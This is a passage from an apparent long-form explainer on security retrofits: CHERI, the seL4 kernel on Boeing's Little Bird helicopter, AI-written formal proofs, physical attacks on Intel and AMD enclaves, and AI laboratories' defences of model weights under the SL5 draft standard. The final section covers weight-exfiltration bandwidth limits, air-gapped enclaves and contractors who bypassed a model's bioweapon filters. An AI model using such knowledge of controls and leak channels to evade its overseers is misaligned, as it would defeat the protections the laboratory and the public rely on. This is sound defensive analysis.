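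Products have therefore started elsewhere. Codasip, which licenses processor designs to chip makers, was the first company to offer CHERI commercially. CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*, a 2026 interview, reports that the board had been exploring a sale of the company nine months earlier. Codasip has since sold its cheaper designs, which lacked CHERI, and concentrated on CHERI processors. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* announced the first chip with CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded devices. The article's author co-founded the company that makes the chip.

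Makers of small devices often control all the software on them and can recompile it together, which phone makers can't do with other companies' apps. Memory tagging and Rust may also give phone makers less reason to adopt CHERI, although Google is pursuing both and has still joined the CHERI Alliance.

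## Putting a verified kernel under existing helicopter software

A company that controls all the software on a device can also confine its old code by putting a small kernel underneath it, without buying new processors. Boeing did this between 2013 and 2017 with the mission software of an experimental helicopter. The kernel was seL4, for which researchers in Sydney had already written a machine-checked proof of correctness. DARPA, the agency formerly called ARPA, paid for the work.

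### A kernel that does very little

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, compared with some 40 million in Linux. It runs programs, divides up memory, and passes messages and hardware signals between programs. It doesn't even have a file system, so anyone who needs one must run it as a separate program on top.

A program on seL4 can act on an object only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to that object with a set of rights over it. Suppose a drone's camera software holds a single capability outside its own area, the right to send messages to the navigation software. It can put data in the navigation software's message buffer and wake that program, but it can't change anything else outside its own memory, even if an attacker has replaced all of its code.

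### What the proofs cover

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes several proofs that build on one another. The first, called functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways its formal specification allows. Later proofs use that specification to show that no program can gain more rights than the access policy gives it or change data that the policy doesn't let it change. If the system's designers configure it under stricter rules, a program also can't learn another program's data without permission. For one family of Arm processors, the researchers extended the proofs to the compiled code, so users of that version don't have to trust the compiler.

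They do have to trust the hardware and, as Heiser (2020) notes, the program that checks the proofs. The presentation *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists further gaps. Nobody had yet verified the code that starts the kernel, and the proofs used a simplified model of the processor's caches and memory-management unit. The proofs also did not rule out timing channels, which Digital had tried to counter with fuzzy time.

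The proofs also varied between versions of the kernel. In 2018, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the version for Arm's virtualisation hardware had only the proof of functional correctness. A retrofit that used that hardware to host Linux therefore ran on a kernel with fewer proofs than a system made entirely of purpose-built programs did.

### Twenty person-years

Klein and colleagues compare the work on seL4 with two other figures.

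| Kernel | Person-years |
|---|---|
| L4Ka::Pistachio, a similar kernel with no significant assurance | 6 |
| seL4: 2 for design and code, 18 for proofs | 20 |
| Estimate for 8,700 lines of C (seL4's size) at the highest Common Criteria level | more than 45.9 |

The last figure comes from a cost model, so it is weaker evidence than the other two. Even so, the proofs took nine times as much work as the design and code. Assurance had added only 58% to the work on LOCK's trusted software. But LOCK's team compared its specifications with only a small part of the code, while seL4's proofs cover nearly all of the kernel.

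Other projects can reuse the kernel and its proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system suited to the approach takes person-weeks of extra proof effort. The kernel's reuse share, as defined earlier, is close to one, so each system that adopts it makes the 18 person-years easier to justify.

### The helicopter before the retrofit

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera, and sends the flight computer instructions on where to fly.

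The mission computer originally ran one large application on Linux. A flaw anywhere in the application or in Linux could give an attacker control of the commands to the flight computer, so all of that code was in the trusted computing base. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme hired a "red team" of professional attackers to test this version in 2013. They gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked. Boeing had designed it to be safe when parts failed, but not when an attacker could choose which parts failed.

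### Three stages

The engineers first moved the whole application, together with its Linux system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project timeline, records that seL4 and its virtualisation support were running on the Little Bird platform by March 2014. This stage was meant to make the next one possible, and protected nothing itself because everything of value was still inside the virtual machine, within reach of an attacker who broke into it.

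Next, the engineers divided the application. One virtual machine held the ground-station link and the mission manager, and another held the camera software. A separate small program shared the network connection between them. They kept the channels between the parts as narrow as they could. An attacker who took over the camera software could no longer read or change the ground-station software. But the ground-station software still ran on Linux, so a flaw reachable through the ground link might still have let an attacker take control of the helicopter.

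In the third stage, the engineers addressed this by rewriting the communications, cryptography and mission-management software as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux. They used Ivory, a language that, like Rust, prevents memory errors. The network program remained ordinary C, but it handles only encrypted traffic, so an attacker who controlled it could corrupt or inject packets but could not forge an authorised command. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine because the engineers judged that rewriting it was not worth the effort. The mission manager has to check any data the camera software sends.

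The isolation between these parts depends on how the engineers configure the kernel. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in one could let two parts communicate when they should be isolated. A tool called CAmkES generates the configuration from a diagram of the components, along with a proof that the configuration matches the diagram. This is one reason Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, could do most of the work.

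The helicopter's security was only partly proved. The argument from the diagram to the security of the whole helicopter was informal, and the proofs about communication between parts covered only one type of connection. Ivory ruled out memory errors in the mission manager but did not show that the mission manager's decisions were right. The isolation had high or nearly high assurance, but the isolated programs had less.

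### The attack in flight

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a routine autonomous mission with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, the mission computer was attacked by rogue camera software and by a virus from a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

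Unusually, the attackers had all the code and documentation, could see all external communication, and started with full administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, confirms that they installed their code in the partition that held no security-critical software. This is a demanding test of isolation, because the attackers start inside one partition and only have to break out of it. Klein and colleagues don't say how long the attackers had, though, and their failure is weaker evidence if they had a week than if they had a year.

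The attackers also began in the part of the system that the designers expected to be compromised, so their failure is weak evidence that the system would withstand someone who tampers with the hardware, jams the radio or controls the ground station. Klein and colleagues explicitly left jamming out of their analysis of a quadcopter with the same layout and assumed that nobody could break its encryption.

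The 2013 and 2017 results also don't measure the effect of seL4 alone. By 2017 the critical programs were new too, and Fisher adds that HACMS researchers had generated the flight computer's low-level code from specialised languages. But containing the camera software depended on the kernel, because that software still ran on an ordinary Linux system with whatever flaws it had.

### Why this retrofit worked

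Earlier retrofits mostly put new controls inside the system they were meant to protect, as labels on GCOS would have done. Boeing's engineers instead put the enforcement underneath the old software and then moved that software, piece by piece, out of the trusted computing base. They did not need to find the flaws in the camera's Linux system, because those flaws no longer endangered the flight. Digital's VAX security kernel had used a similar arrangement, but its code was not formally verified.

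The helicopter also suited the method. Its most important security property, that only authorised commands reach the flight computer, depends mainly on which parts can communicate with each other. According to Klein and colleagues, the method helps less if the arrangement of parts changes while the system is running, or if security depends on many large trusted components. An office computer has both problems, since people keep installing programs and expect them all to open the same files.

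Funding also mattered, because a vendor could hardly have sold the first stage, which gave no protection. DARPA could pay for it because it was funding the finished design, not each stage on its merits. The engineers worked incrementally, but they had chosen the final architecture's foundation before they moved any code, much as Wi-Fi's engineers had begun work on AES before they released TKIP.

### Harmful commands in the correct form

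Isolation and authentication don't help if an authorised command is dangerous. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an order to open a drone's parachute while it is climbing. The documentation of ArduPilot, a popular autopilot, says that the drone must not be gaining altitude when the parachute opens, but earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce this. They also found that a series of settings, each within its permitted range, could together make a drone crash.

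HACMS had produced a high-assurance autopilot for small drones, SMACCMPilot, which accepted only authenticated commands in the correct form. The parachute order would pass both tests if it came from a disgruntled employee or a hijacked ground station. These examples show that a guarantee about the form of messages doesn't rule out harmful commands, but they come from ordinary drone software, so they don't show that anyone could have crashed the Little Bird this way.

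One remedy is a monitor that checks each command against rules about the drone's current state. A monitor alone is not enough either, because an attacker who takes over the drone's network software can bypass it. Amorim and colleagues therefore used seL4 to separate the network software from the monitor and the autopilot, so that every command had to go through the monitor. They built this for simulated drones running ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used autopilot.

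SMACCMPilot never came into wide use, probably because drone owners already had ArduPilot and PX4. Both support a common protocol with more than 300 commands, and a more secure replacement would have had to match the features owners relied on. Owners have to change much less under the 2025 design, which leaves the autopilot in place and adds protection around it.

### After HACMS

In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to try to take control of the programme's quadcopter. They failed, according to the seL4 project's own website. An open contest draws people the designers did not select, but a convention gives them little time. The project lists both this event and the helicopter flight as technology demonstrations. HACMS also put seL4 in trucks and a land robot.

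Klein and colleagues reported that by 2018 the kernel was also used outside the programme, in aerospace, autonomous aviation and connected devices. LOCK's type enforcement had spread to ordinary systems without its assurance. With HACMS, the component with the strongest proofs spread, while the verified autopilot that ran on it found few users. An autopilot has to compete with the one users already know, whereas a kernel can run beneath many products without their users noticing.

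### Proofs for software already in use

HACMS engineers isolated most of the old code because proving anything about it would have cost too much. AI is lowering that cost. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* why proofs suit language models, even though the models often produce plausible nonsense. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can keep trying until it succeeds, and nobody has to trust the model.

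In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a large trial of the idea. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. Even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

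Claude turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The proofs treat each program as a single-threaded RISC-V binary with a fixed amount of memory, and rely on a model of how Linux behaves.

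When one of these programs passes a file to an image decoder, the theorem covers every file below the size limit. It doesn't show that the decoder produces the right picture, and it doesn't cover functions that the test never calls. A flaw in Linux could still let an attacker in. Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, so the binary on a user's machine is usually not the one in the proof. The figure of 123 counts only successes, some of them after Claude had patched bugs in the code. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it had failed to prove.

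The work took a few weeks. It produced 180 million lines of proofs (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million per library. No team of people could have written that much. The work still isn't directly comparable to seL4's 18 person-years, because seL4's proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than running without a crash.

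Two projects announced within the next three weeks went further. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, including the standard C library compiled into it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes using AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the unmodified Arm machine code of the library behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proofs cover properties of the protocol itself, such as the secrecy of the exchange in which two phones agree on keys. These properties are closer to what users want from Signal than the absence of crashes.

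### What people still have to check

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust, because the proof checker can't verify that they describe the right thing. Those lines are 0.4% of the total but nearly three times the size of seL4. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing sound assumptions. Their company sells this kind of expertise, but their argument fits McLean's old objection to the Bell-LaPadula theorem.

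Software beneath a verified program can also fail. The programmer kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the runtime of the Lean language, the supporting code that every Lean program needs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). An advantage of the approach Leip describes is that a proof about the complete binary would have to cover that code too.

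Proofs that take little time and labor could also reduce the delays that hurt LOCK and the VAX kernel. If a model can repair a proof overnight, a vendor can keep a verified product up to date. Such proofs also let a vendor strengthen the evidence for old code without first changing the architecture, although the amount of trusted code stays the same until someone isolates part of it.

Neither method would have stopped the parachute from opening during a climb unless someone had first written a rule against this as a requirement. ArduPilot's documentation already contained the rule, so a specification based on it would have exposed the missing check. A model deriving the specification from the code would probably have treated the code's behaviour as correct.

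## Confidential computing and the protections given up for scale

Amazon's isolation engine keeps one customer's virtual machine apart from another's, but every customer still has to trust Amazon, which owns the server. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a program's data before sending it to memory and stops other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, from reading it. Intel's first version also detected tampering with the memory chips, but Intel gave up that protection when it adapted the technology for large servers.

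### How attestation works

A customer can't see whether a rented server has a genuine secure processor or software that imitates one. The processor therefore provides attestation, a signed report of what it is running. As a program loads, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one before sending any data.

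Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. If the server's owner alters the program to copy the records elsewhere, the program's fingerprint changes and the hospital withholds the records. But the fingerprint only identifies which program is running, so it will still match if the hospital's own program has a flaw.

### Intel's first design

Intel brought Software Guard Extensions (SGX) to PC processors in 2015. SGX let a program put its most sensitive part, such as a password store, in an enclave, which is a region of memory that the operating system can't read.

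Memory chips sit outside the processor, so someone with the right equipment can read or alter data on the way to them. *SecScale* (2024) describes how the first SGX protected this data. Every block had a counter that rose by one at each write. The processor used the counter in the encryption, so the same value produced different encrypted data each time it was written. A keyed checksum revealed any alteration.

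An attacker could still try to restore an old block together with its old counter and checksum. To prevent this, the processor arranged the counters in a tree, in which each level counted changes to the level below, and kept the top of the tree on the chip, where it would no longer match the old data. This guarantee that memory is current, called freshness, matters even when the attacker can't decrypt anything. For example, if an enclave allows ten wrong passwords, an attacker who can restore the memory from before the first guess can reset the count and keep guessing indefinitely.

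Intel excluded side channels, which leak information through things such as timing and shared parts of the processor, from SGX's threat model. In 2018, researchers used a side-channel attack called Foreshadow to extract SGX's attestation keys. The first SGX therefore had strong memory protection but was not a high-assurance system.

### What the server version dropped

Cloud customers wanted to run whole applications in enclaves, which required far more memory. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, explain why the tree made this difficult. Each new level let the tree cover eight times as much memory, but also took up memory and gave the processor more to fetch. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte. This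 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels.

Intel removed the tree and the counters. The table condenses its own comparison of the two versions.

| Attack on memory | First SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or restores data | Protected | Protected |
| Hardware reads data | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, not as it changes |
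| Hardware alters data | Protected | Not protected |
| Hardware restores old data | Protected | Not protected |

To keep software out of enclaves, Intel marked enclave data with a spare bit in the memory's error-correction storage. It also added a start-up check that no two enclave addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel kept protection against alteration and replay on the links between processors. This required much less overhead, because a link needs only a running count of messages, while the tree needed a counter for every block of memory.

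Intel mainly wanted existing enclave programs to run unchanged on servers, so developers who did not read the paper had little reason to notice the lost protections. Buyers would have noticed slower processors. *The Economics of Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2023) applies the used-car argument to chips, whose speed customers can easily measure. In one of its experiments, the average user valued a 10% loss of performance at about two dollars a day.

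### Whole virtual machines and GPUs

Even with more memory, developers had to adapt their programs to run in enclaves. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing systems with few changes. In exchange, they have to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine, often Linux, whereas the first SGX left the operating system out of the trusted computing base.

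SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory and keeps a table of which machine owns each page, which stops the hypervisor from altering a customer's pages. But the encryption in TDX, SEV-SNP and server SGX lacks freshness. Intel and AMD also exclude attacks that use devices on the memory bus from their threat models.

NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the GPUs that run AI models. Its design needs a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, which exchanges data with the GPU over an encrypted connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, notes that even on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's protection. It adds that commercial threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks.

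### Physical attacks for under $1,000

Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for watching a server's memory traffic at about $170,000. In 2025, academic researchers watched this traffic using second-hand equipment and home-made circuit boards. Each of these attacks used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | Products affected |
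|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | under $50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | about $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's GPUs indirectly |
| DDRop (2026) | described as low | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

The first two costs come from The Hacker News (2025). DDR5 is the newer kind of memory, so TEE.fail and DDRop reach current servers.

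WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted data as it moves to and from memory. Because the encryption doesn't use counters, the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. If an address holds either "yes" or "no", an observer sees two patterns and can tell when the value changes. With enough such observations, Chuang and colleagues recovered an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

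The key is worth far more than the data on one server, because its holder can sign a false report for a program that runs with no protection. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A server's owner already has that control.

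Battering RAM and DDRop both exploit the missing freshness. In December 2024, BadRAM, an attack on SEV-SNP that cost about $10, made two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD responded with a start-up check like Intel's. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check and interferes with memory access later. DDR5 made this trick impractical, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes some writes disappear instead, which leaves the old data in place. The paper compares the encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. Each fix removed one way of feeding the processor old data, but the processor still had no way to detect it.

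Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw to repair. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considered such attacks out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so customers would have to buy new ones.

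### Trusting the building

The exclusion is easier to defend for a large cloud company's server than for a stranger's. Cloud companies guard their data centres, and a technician would have to attach a device to the right server unnoticed. Many customers worry more about a remote hacker who takes over the hypervisor, or an administrator who browses their files. Confidential computing can stop both without freshness. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) relied on this argument when researchers reported a different attack on TDX. The company, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, concluded that its products were not directly affected because they ran at cloud providers it trusted.

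Johnson and colleagues wrote that hosts would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", but a customer who relies on guarded buildings has to trust the host to guard them and to refuse a government that wants access. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

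Some blockchain services let anyone with a suitable server join from anywhere, so they could not rely on a guarded building. Secret Network, which uses SGX to keep transactions private, gave every server the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single server, which exposed the whole network. Some services have since begun to check that a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only listed processors.

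Guards also don't help against attacks that need only software. Researchers published several such attacks on AMD's processors in 2026. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor could read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers a protected machine's data from inside the processor. SEV-SNP's stated purpose is to keep the hypervisor out, so AMD can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope.

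*Mior* and *SKYFALL* concern faults that AMD may be able to correct, while the lack of freshness is part of the design. But a leaked key can remain useful to an attacker after the fault that exposed it is corrected. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan server processors that extracts the seed from which a chip derives its attestation keys. These keys are supposed to show which firmware version is running, so someone with the seed could make a vulnerable server appear to have the latest update.

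### What breaks when the hardware changes

In 2021 Intel began omitting SGX from new consumer processors. Copy protection on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs required SGX on a PC, so licensed player software could not play the discs on the new machines. People who owned discs and a drive had to keep an old computer or buy a separate player. A film company could tolerate this because few people watched discs on PCs, but a service that holds its customers' keys in enclaves would find it harder to switch away from SGX.

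Server users now face a similar change. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server processors in favour of TDX. Secret Network and others that built their services around enclaves will have to move them into virtual machines, which require trusting more code. Intel also has work to do, because TDX's attestation depends on a small SGX enclave to certify its signing keys. This reuse saved Intel from building a second system, but let Chuang and colleagues forge reports for both SGX and TDX with one stolen key.

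Attestation has a better chance of lasting, because the customer's side of it, checking a signature and comparing a fingerprint, need not change when the memory encryption does. Companies have already built large services on it, including Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. But the protocols that connect customers to an attested server need repair. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer can verify a genuine server and still send data to a malicious one, because the attestation report establishes what software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system.

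Intel could probably strengthen SGX's memory protection without requiring changes to existing programs. SGX already lets a processor report which kind of memory protection it offers, and Johnson and colleagues say SGX was not designed around a single kind. Programs that ran unchanged when Intel removed the integrity tree should also run unchanged if Intel replaces it with something better.

The obstacle is finding a design that is fast enough with a terabyte of memory. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, name two thorough remedies. One is strong cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm all abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the processor's package, where an interposer can't easily reach it, but this limits how much memory a server can have. Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026), in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, return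 to the first remedy. Adding a nonce, a number used only once, to each encryption would stop repeated values from looking the same when encrypted, but it would not provide freshness by itself.

Even with a good design, customers would have to reject reports from older processors. If they accepted both kinds, as Wi-Fi's mixed mode did, an attacker could use an old server. Cloud companies would therefore have to replace many existing servers before most customers could insist on the new protection.

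### Leaving out the main processor

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's GPUs because their protection depends on the server's main processor. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) designed an alternative for Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator that does much the same job as a GPU. They trust only the accelerator and treat the main processor and all its software as hostile.

The owner of an AI model and the user who sends it data each set up a separate secret key with the accelerator. The server copies the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator then cuts off the server's access to that memory and confirms the cutoff before decrypting anything. After running the model, it encrypts the answer with the user's key and lets the server collect it.

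Encryption protects the model on its way into the accelerator, but the server still chooses which operations to send. It could add one that copies part of the model into the answer, exposing that part to whoever receives the output. To prevent this, the accelerator checks the programs and their order against codes that the model's owner and the user supplied.

The protection slows large models very little, because encryption takes far less time than the model's calculations. Dhar and colleagues generally measured less than 0.1% extra time per answer on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, took 16% longer on very short inputs and 0.9% longer on inputs of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). Developers could keep using PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, without changing their programs.

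The design has its own gaps. It does not address side channels, and Dhar and colleagues give only an informal argument for its security. The accelerator boots a minimal version of Linux, which is therefore part of the trusted computing base. The model is also unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while it runs. That memory is inside the chip's package, which makes it harder to tap than a removable module, but an intelligence service might still be able to do so. The tests used one accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion parameters. The largest models run on many accelerators, which would also have to protect the data they exchange.

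Still, Dhar and colleagues added all this to a chip that Huawei was already selling, by changing its firmware and drivers. They could do this because the chip already had a secret key in hardware, instructions for fast encryption, and a memory controller that its firmware could reprogram to block the server's access. Intel's engineers could not do the same after TEE.fail, because the part that needed to change was fixed in silicon.

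## Which parts of nation-state security AI laboratories can add later

Huawei's chip, unlike Intel's, already had the circuits that a stronger design needed. An AI laboratory that wants to keep out foreign intelligence services faces the same kind of limit in its chips, buildings, networks and staff. It most needs to protect a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and remove its safety restrictions.

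### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory and sets out the usual scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders |
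| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues, who published a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026, compare the last kind of operation to the work of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of published research. They may work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use access that their government has built up over decades.

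Because the levels refer to attackers, a laboratory can fall to a lower level as attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covers a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Breaking in falls far short of copying the weights. But if AI gives three people some of the abilities of a crime syndicate, defences that used to be adequate for SL2 may no longer be.

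The scale also contains little about evidence. Nobody can directly observe whether a site would stop a top-priority state operation, so a claim to have reached SL5 would have to rest on assurance.

### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who leads the group behind the draft standard, informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4 (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). She said some were much further behind.

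The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The fullest retelling, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Either way, they are at least two levels short of SL5. The reviews do not show much progress since Thiergart's estimate, though different people made the two judgements and may have used the scale differently.

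Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That complaint about the evidence is reasonable, since an outsider can't see most of a company's controls, but it does little to narrow the gap. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its own risk report of August 2026 that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said that sophisticated insiders, and states that string together previously unknown flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no other frontier developer could stop these attackers either.

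A laboratory can also lose control of a model without losing the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key let them send requests to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but nobody took the weights. Most of the SL5 draft is about keeping the weights inside the laboratory, and it would not have addressed the contractors' dishonesty.

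### A narrow way out of the building

Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI laboratories, data-centre companies and government. The task force aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on work that has to start years ahead because the capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

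The proposed network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but each must meet the standard. The protected models run only in weight enclaves inside the network. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run most of their experiments in the wider network and send requests to the enclave.

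Each enclave has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works even if an attacker controls all the software inside, so it has much of the appeal of a security kernel. A device that only limits the data rate can be small enough to analyse completely, whereas a leading laboratory may have billions of lines of code, as Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

The draft sets no figure for the limit, but the arithmetic is simple. If a model takes up *S* bytes and the link carries *R* bits a second, copying it takes

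8*S* / (86,400 × *R*) days.

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. An ordinary data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second could transfer it out in under three minutes. The table assumes the attacker has the whole capped link to themselves. It also shows how much text the link could carry, at four bytes per token.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Text the link can carry |
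|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 3.1 million tokens a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 310,000 tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5.1 years | 3,100 tokens a second |

A limit of 1 megabit a second may not be safe, because an SL5 attacker may have years to steal the weights, and compressing them to half a byte each would halve the time needed. However, an attacker who used the whole link would stop everyone's work and be noticed. One who used only a tenth of it would need about five years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

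But the laboratory needs the same link. Suppose 100,000 copies of the model work as researchers, each producing 50 tokens a second. Sending all that text out of the enclave requires a link of 160 megabits a second, which could carry out the weights in 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave, or combining results inside the enclave. If only 1% of the text has to leave, 1.6 megabits a second is enough, and copying the weights at that speed would take 116 days.

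A laboratory could install the limiting device quite late, but its researchers would find it much harder to learn at short notice to work with 1% of the output. The device and their way of working have to be compatible, and changing the research software and people's habits would take the longest.

The limit does not protect small secrets. Thiergart points out that a valuable training method may be only a couple of lines of code, which would pass through even the slowest link in the table in a fraction of a second. Like the reference monitor, the limit also has to be on every path, but it covers only the cable. A disk in someone's pocket or a radio signal from a server would bypass it, which is why the same standard deals with walls and staff at such length.

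### Walls, racks and chips

The building requirements come from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. All equipment on the SL5 network sits in a "red zone" whose walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The zone has no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Pairs of interlocking doors stop anyone from following an authorised person in.

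The zone also needs protection against eavesdropping, because computers give off faint radio waves and disturb the power supply in ways that depend on what they are doing. The draft calls for radio shielding and separate power conditioning, built in during construction as far as practicable. Servers that process protected models also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over most of the radio spectrum. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks inside a shielded building need the full 100 decibels.

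Racks are equipment, so a laboratory could in principle swap them. A continuous metal shell is harder to add because every cable, pipe and air duct needs treatment where it crosses the shell, and an AI data centre has many of them. Builders would also have to work around running machines or shut them down.

Chip security features have the longest lead time. The draft calls for AI accelerators that hold secret keys the server can't reach, control access to their own memory, encrypt what they send to one another and resist physical tampering. Designers have to settle these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A laboratory that asks for them once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developing such features takes years.

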